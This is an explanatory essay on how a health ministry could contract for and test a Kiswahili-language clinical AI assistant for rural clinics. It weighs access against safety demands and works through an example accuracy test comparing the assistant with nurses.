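Suppose an East African health ministry wants an AI assistant for 300 rural clinics. Nurses would describe a patient's symptoms in Kiswahili, and the assistant would suggest a diagnosis and flag anyone who needs a hospital. A foreign company offers one as an online service and charges per visit. The inclusive development and safety agendas would lead the ministry to ask for different things.

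| Subject | To widen access | To prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Kiswahili by voice and text, on cheap phones | Test results in Kiswahili, including for dangerous advice |
| Price and hosting | A capped price and the right to move to another model | Secure servers and limits on what the assistant can do alone |
| Patient data | National control and a share in products made from the data | Protection against leaks and theft |
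| Staff | Training for nurses and local engineers | A nurse who makes the final decision and can overrule the system |
| Updates | The right to adapt the model | Notice of every change, and a new test before use |
| Failure | Service that continues if a foreign government cuts access | A way to switch the system off, and prompt incident reports |

The ministry could begin with a small test. Suppose the company reports that its assistant recognises 95 per cent of urgent cases in English. Local doctors write 200 urgent cases in Kiswahili, in the words nurses would use, and the assistant recognises 176, or 88 per cent. With a sample of that size, the true figure probably lies between 83 and 92 per cent, so the system is almost certainly worse in Kiswahili. If the clinics see 10,000 urgent patients a year, the assistant would miss 700 more of them at 88 per cent than at 95 per cent.

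That does not settle whether to buy the assistant, because nurses without it also miss urgent cases. The doctors should give the same 200 cases to a group of nurses. If the nurses recognise 75 per cent of urgent cases alone and 90 per cent with the assistant, refusing to buy it would do more harm than a careful trial. The assistant could still fail with infants or pregnant women despite a good average. According to the Global Network Initiative, the civil-society coalitions that assessed the Geneva Dialogue want compulsory minimum performance levels for different groups of patients in clinical AI. The ministry could write such levels into the contract.

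Some of its demands conflict. Engineers who adapt the model may weaken its safeguards, so each adaptation needs a new test. Switching the model off protects patients from a faulty update but leaves clinics without its help, so nurses must keep practising the old procedure. The ministry cannot find out for itself whether the underlying model would help someone make a biological weapon. It would need results from a testing institute abroad and a promise that the institute or the company will pass on later warnings.

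The ministry should also publish the contract and the test results. Only 18 per cent of the countries that Adams and colleagues assessed require governments to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, which leaves few ministries able to learn from a neighbour's mistakes. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could use the same 200 Kiswahili test cases, and a company that wanted all three contracts would have good reason to fix the failures the tests revealed.
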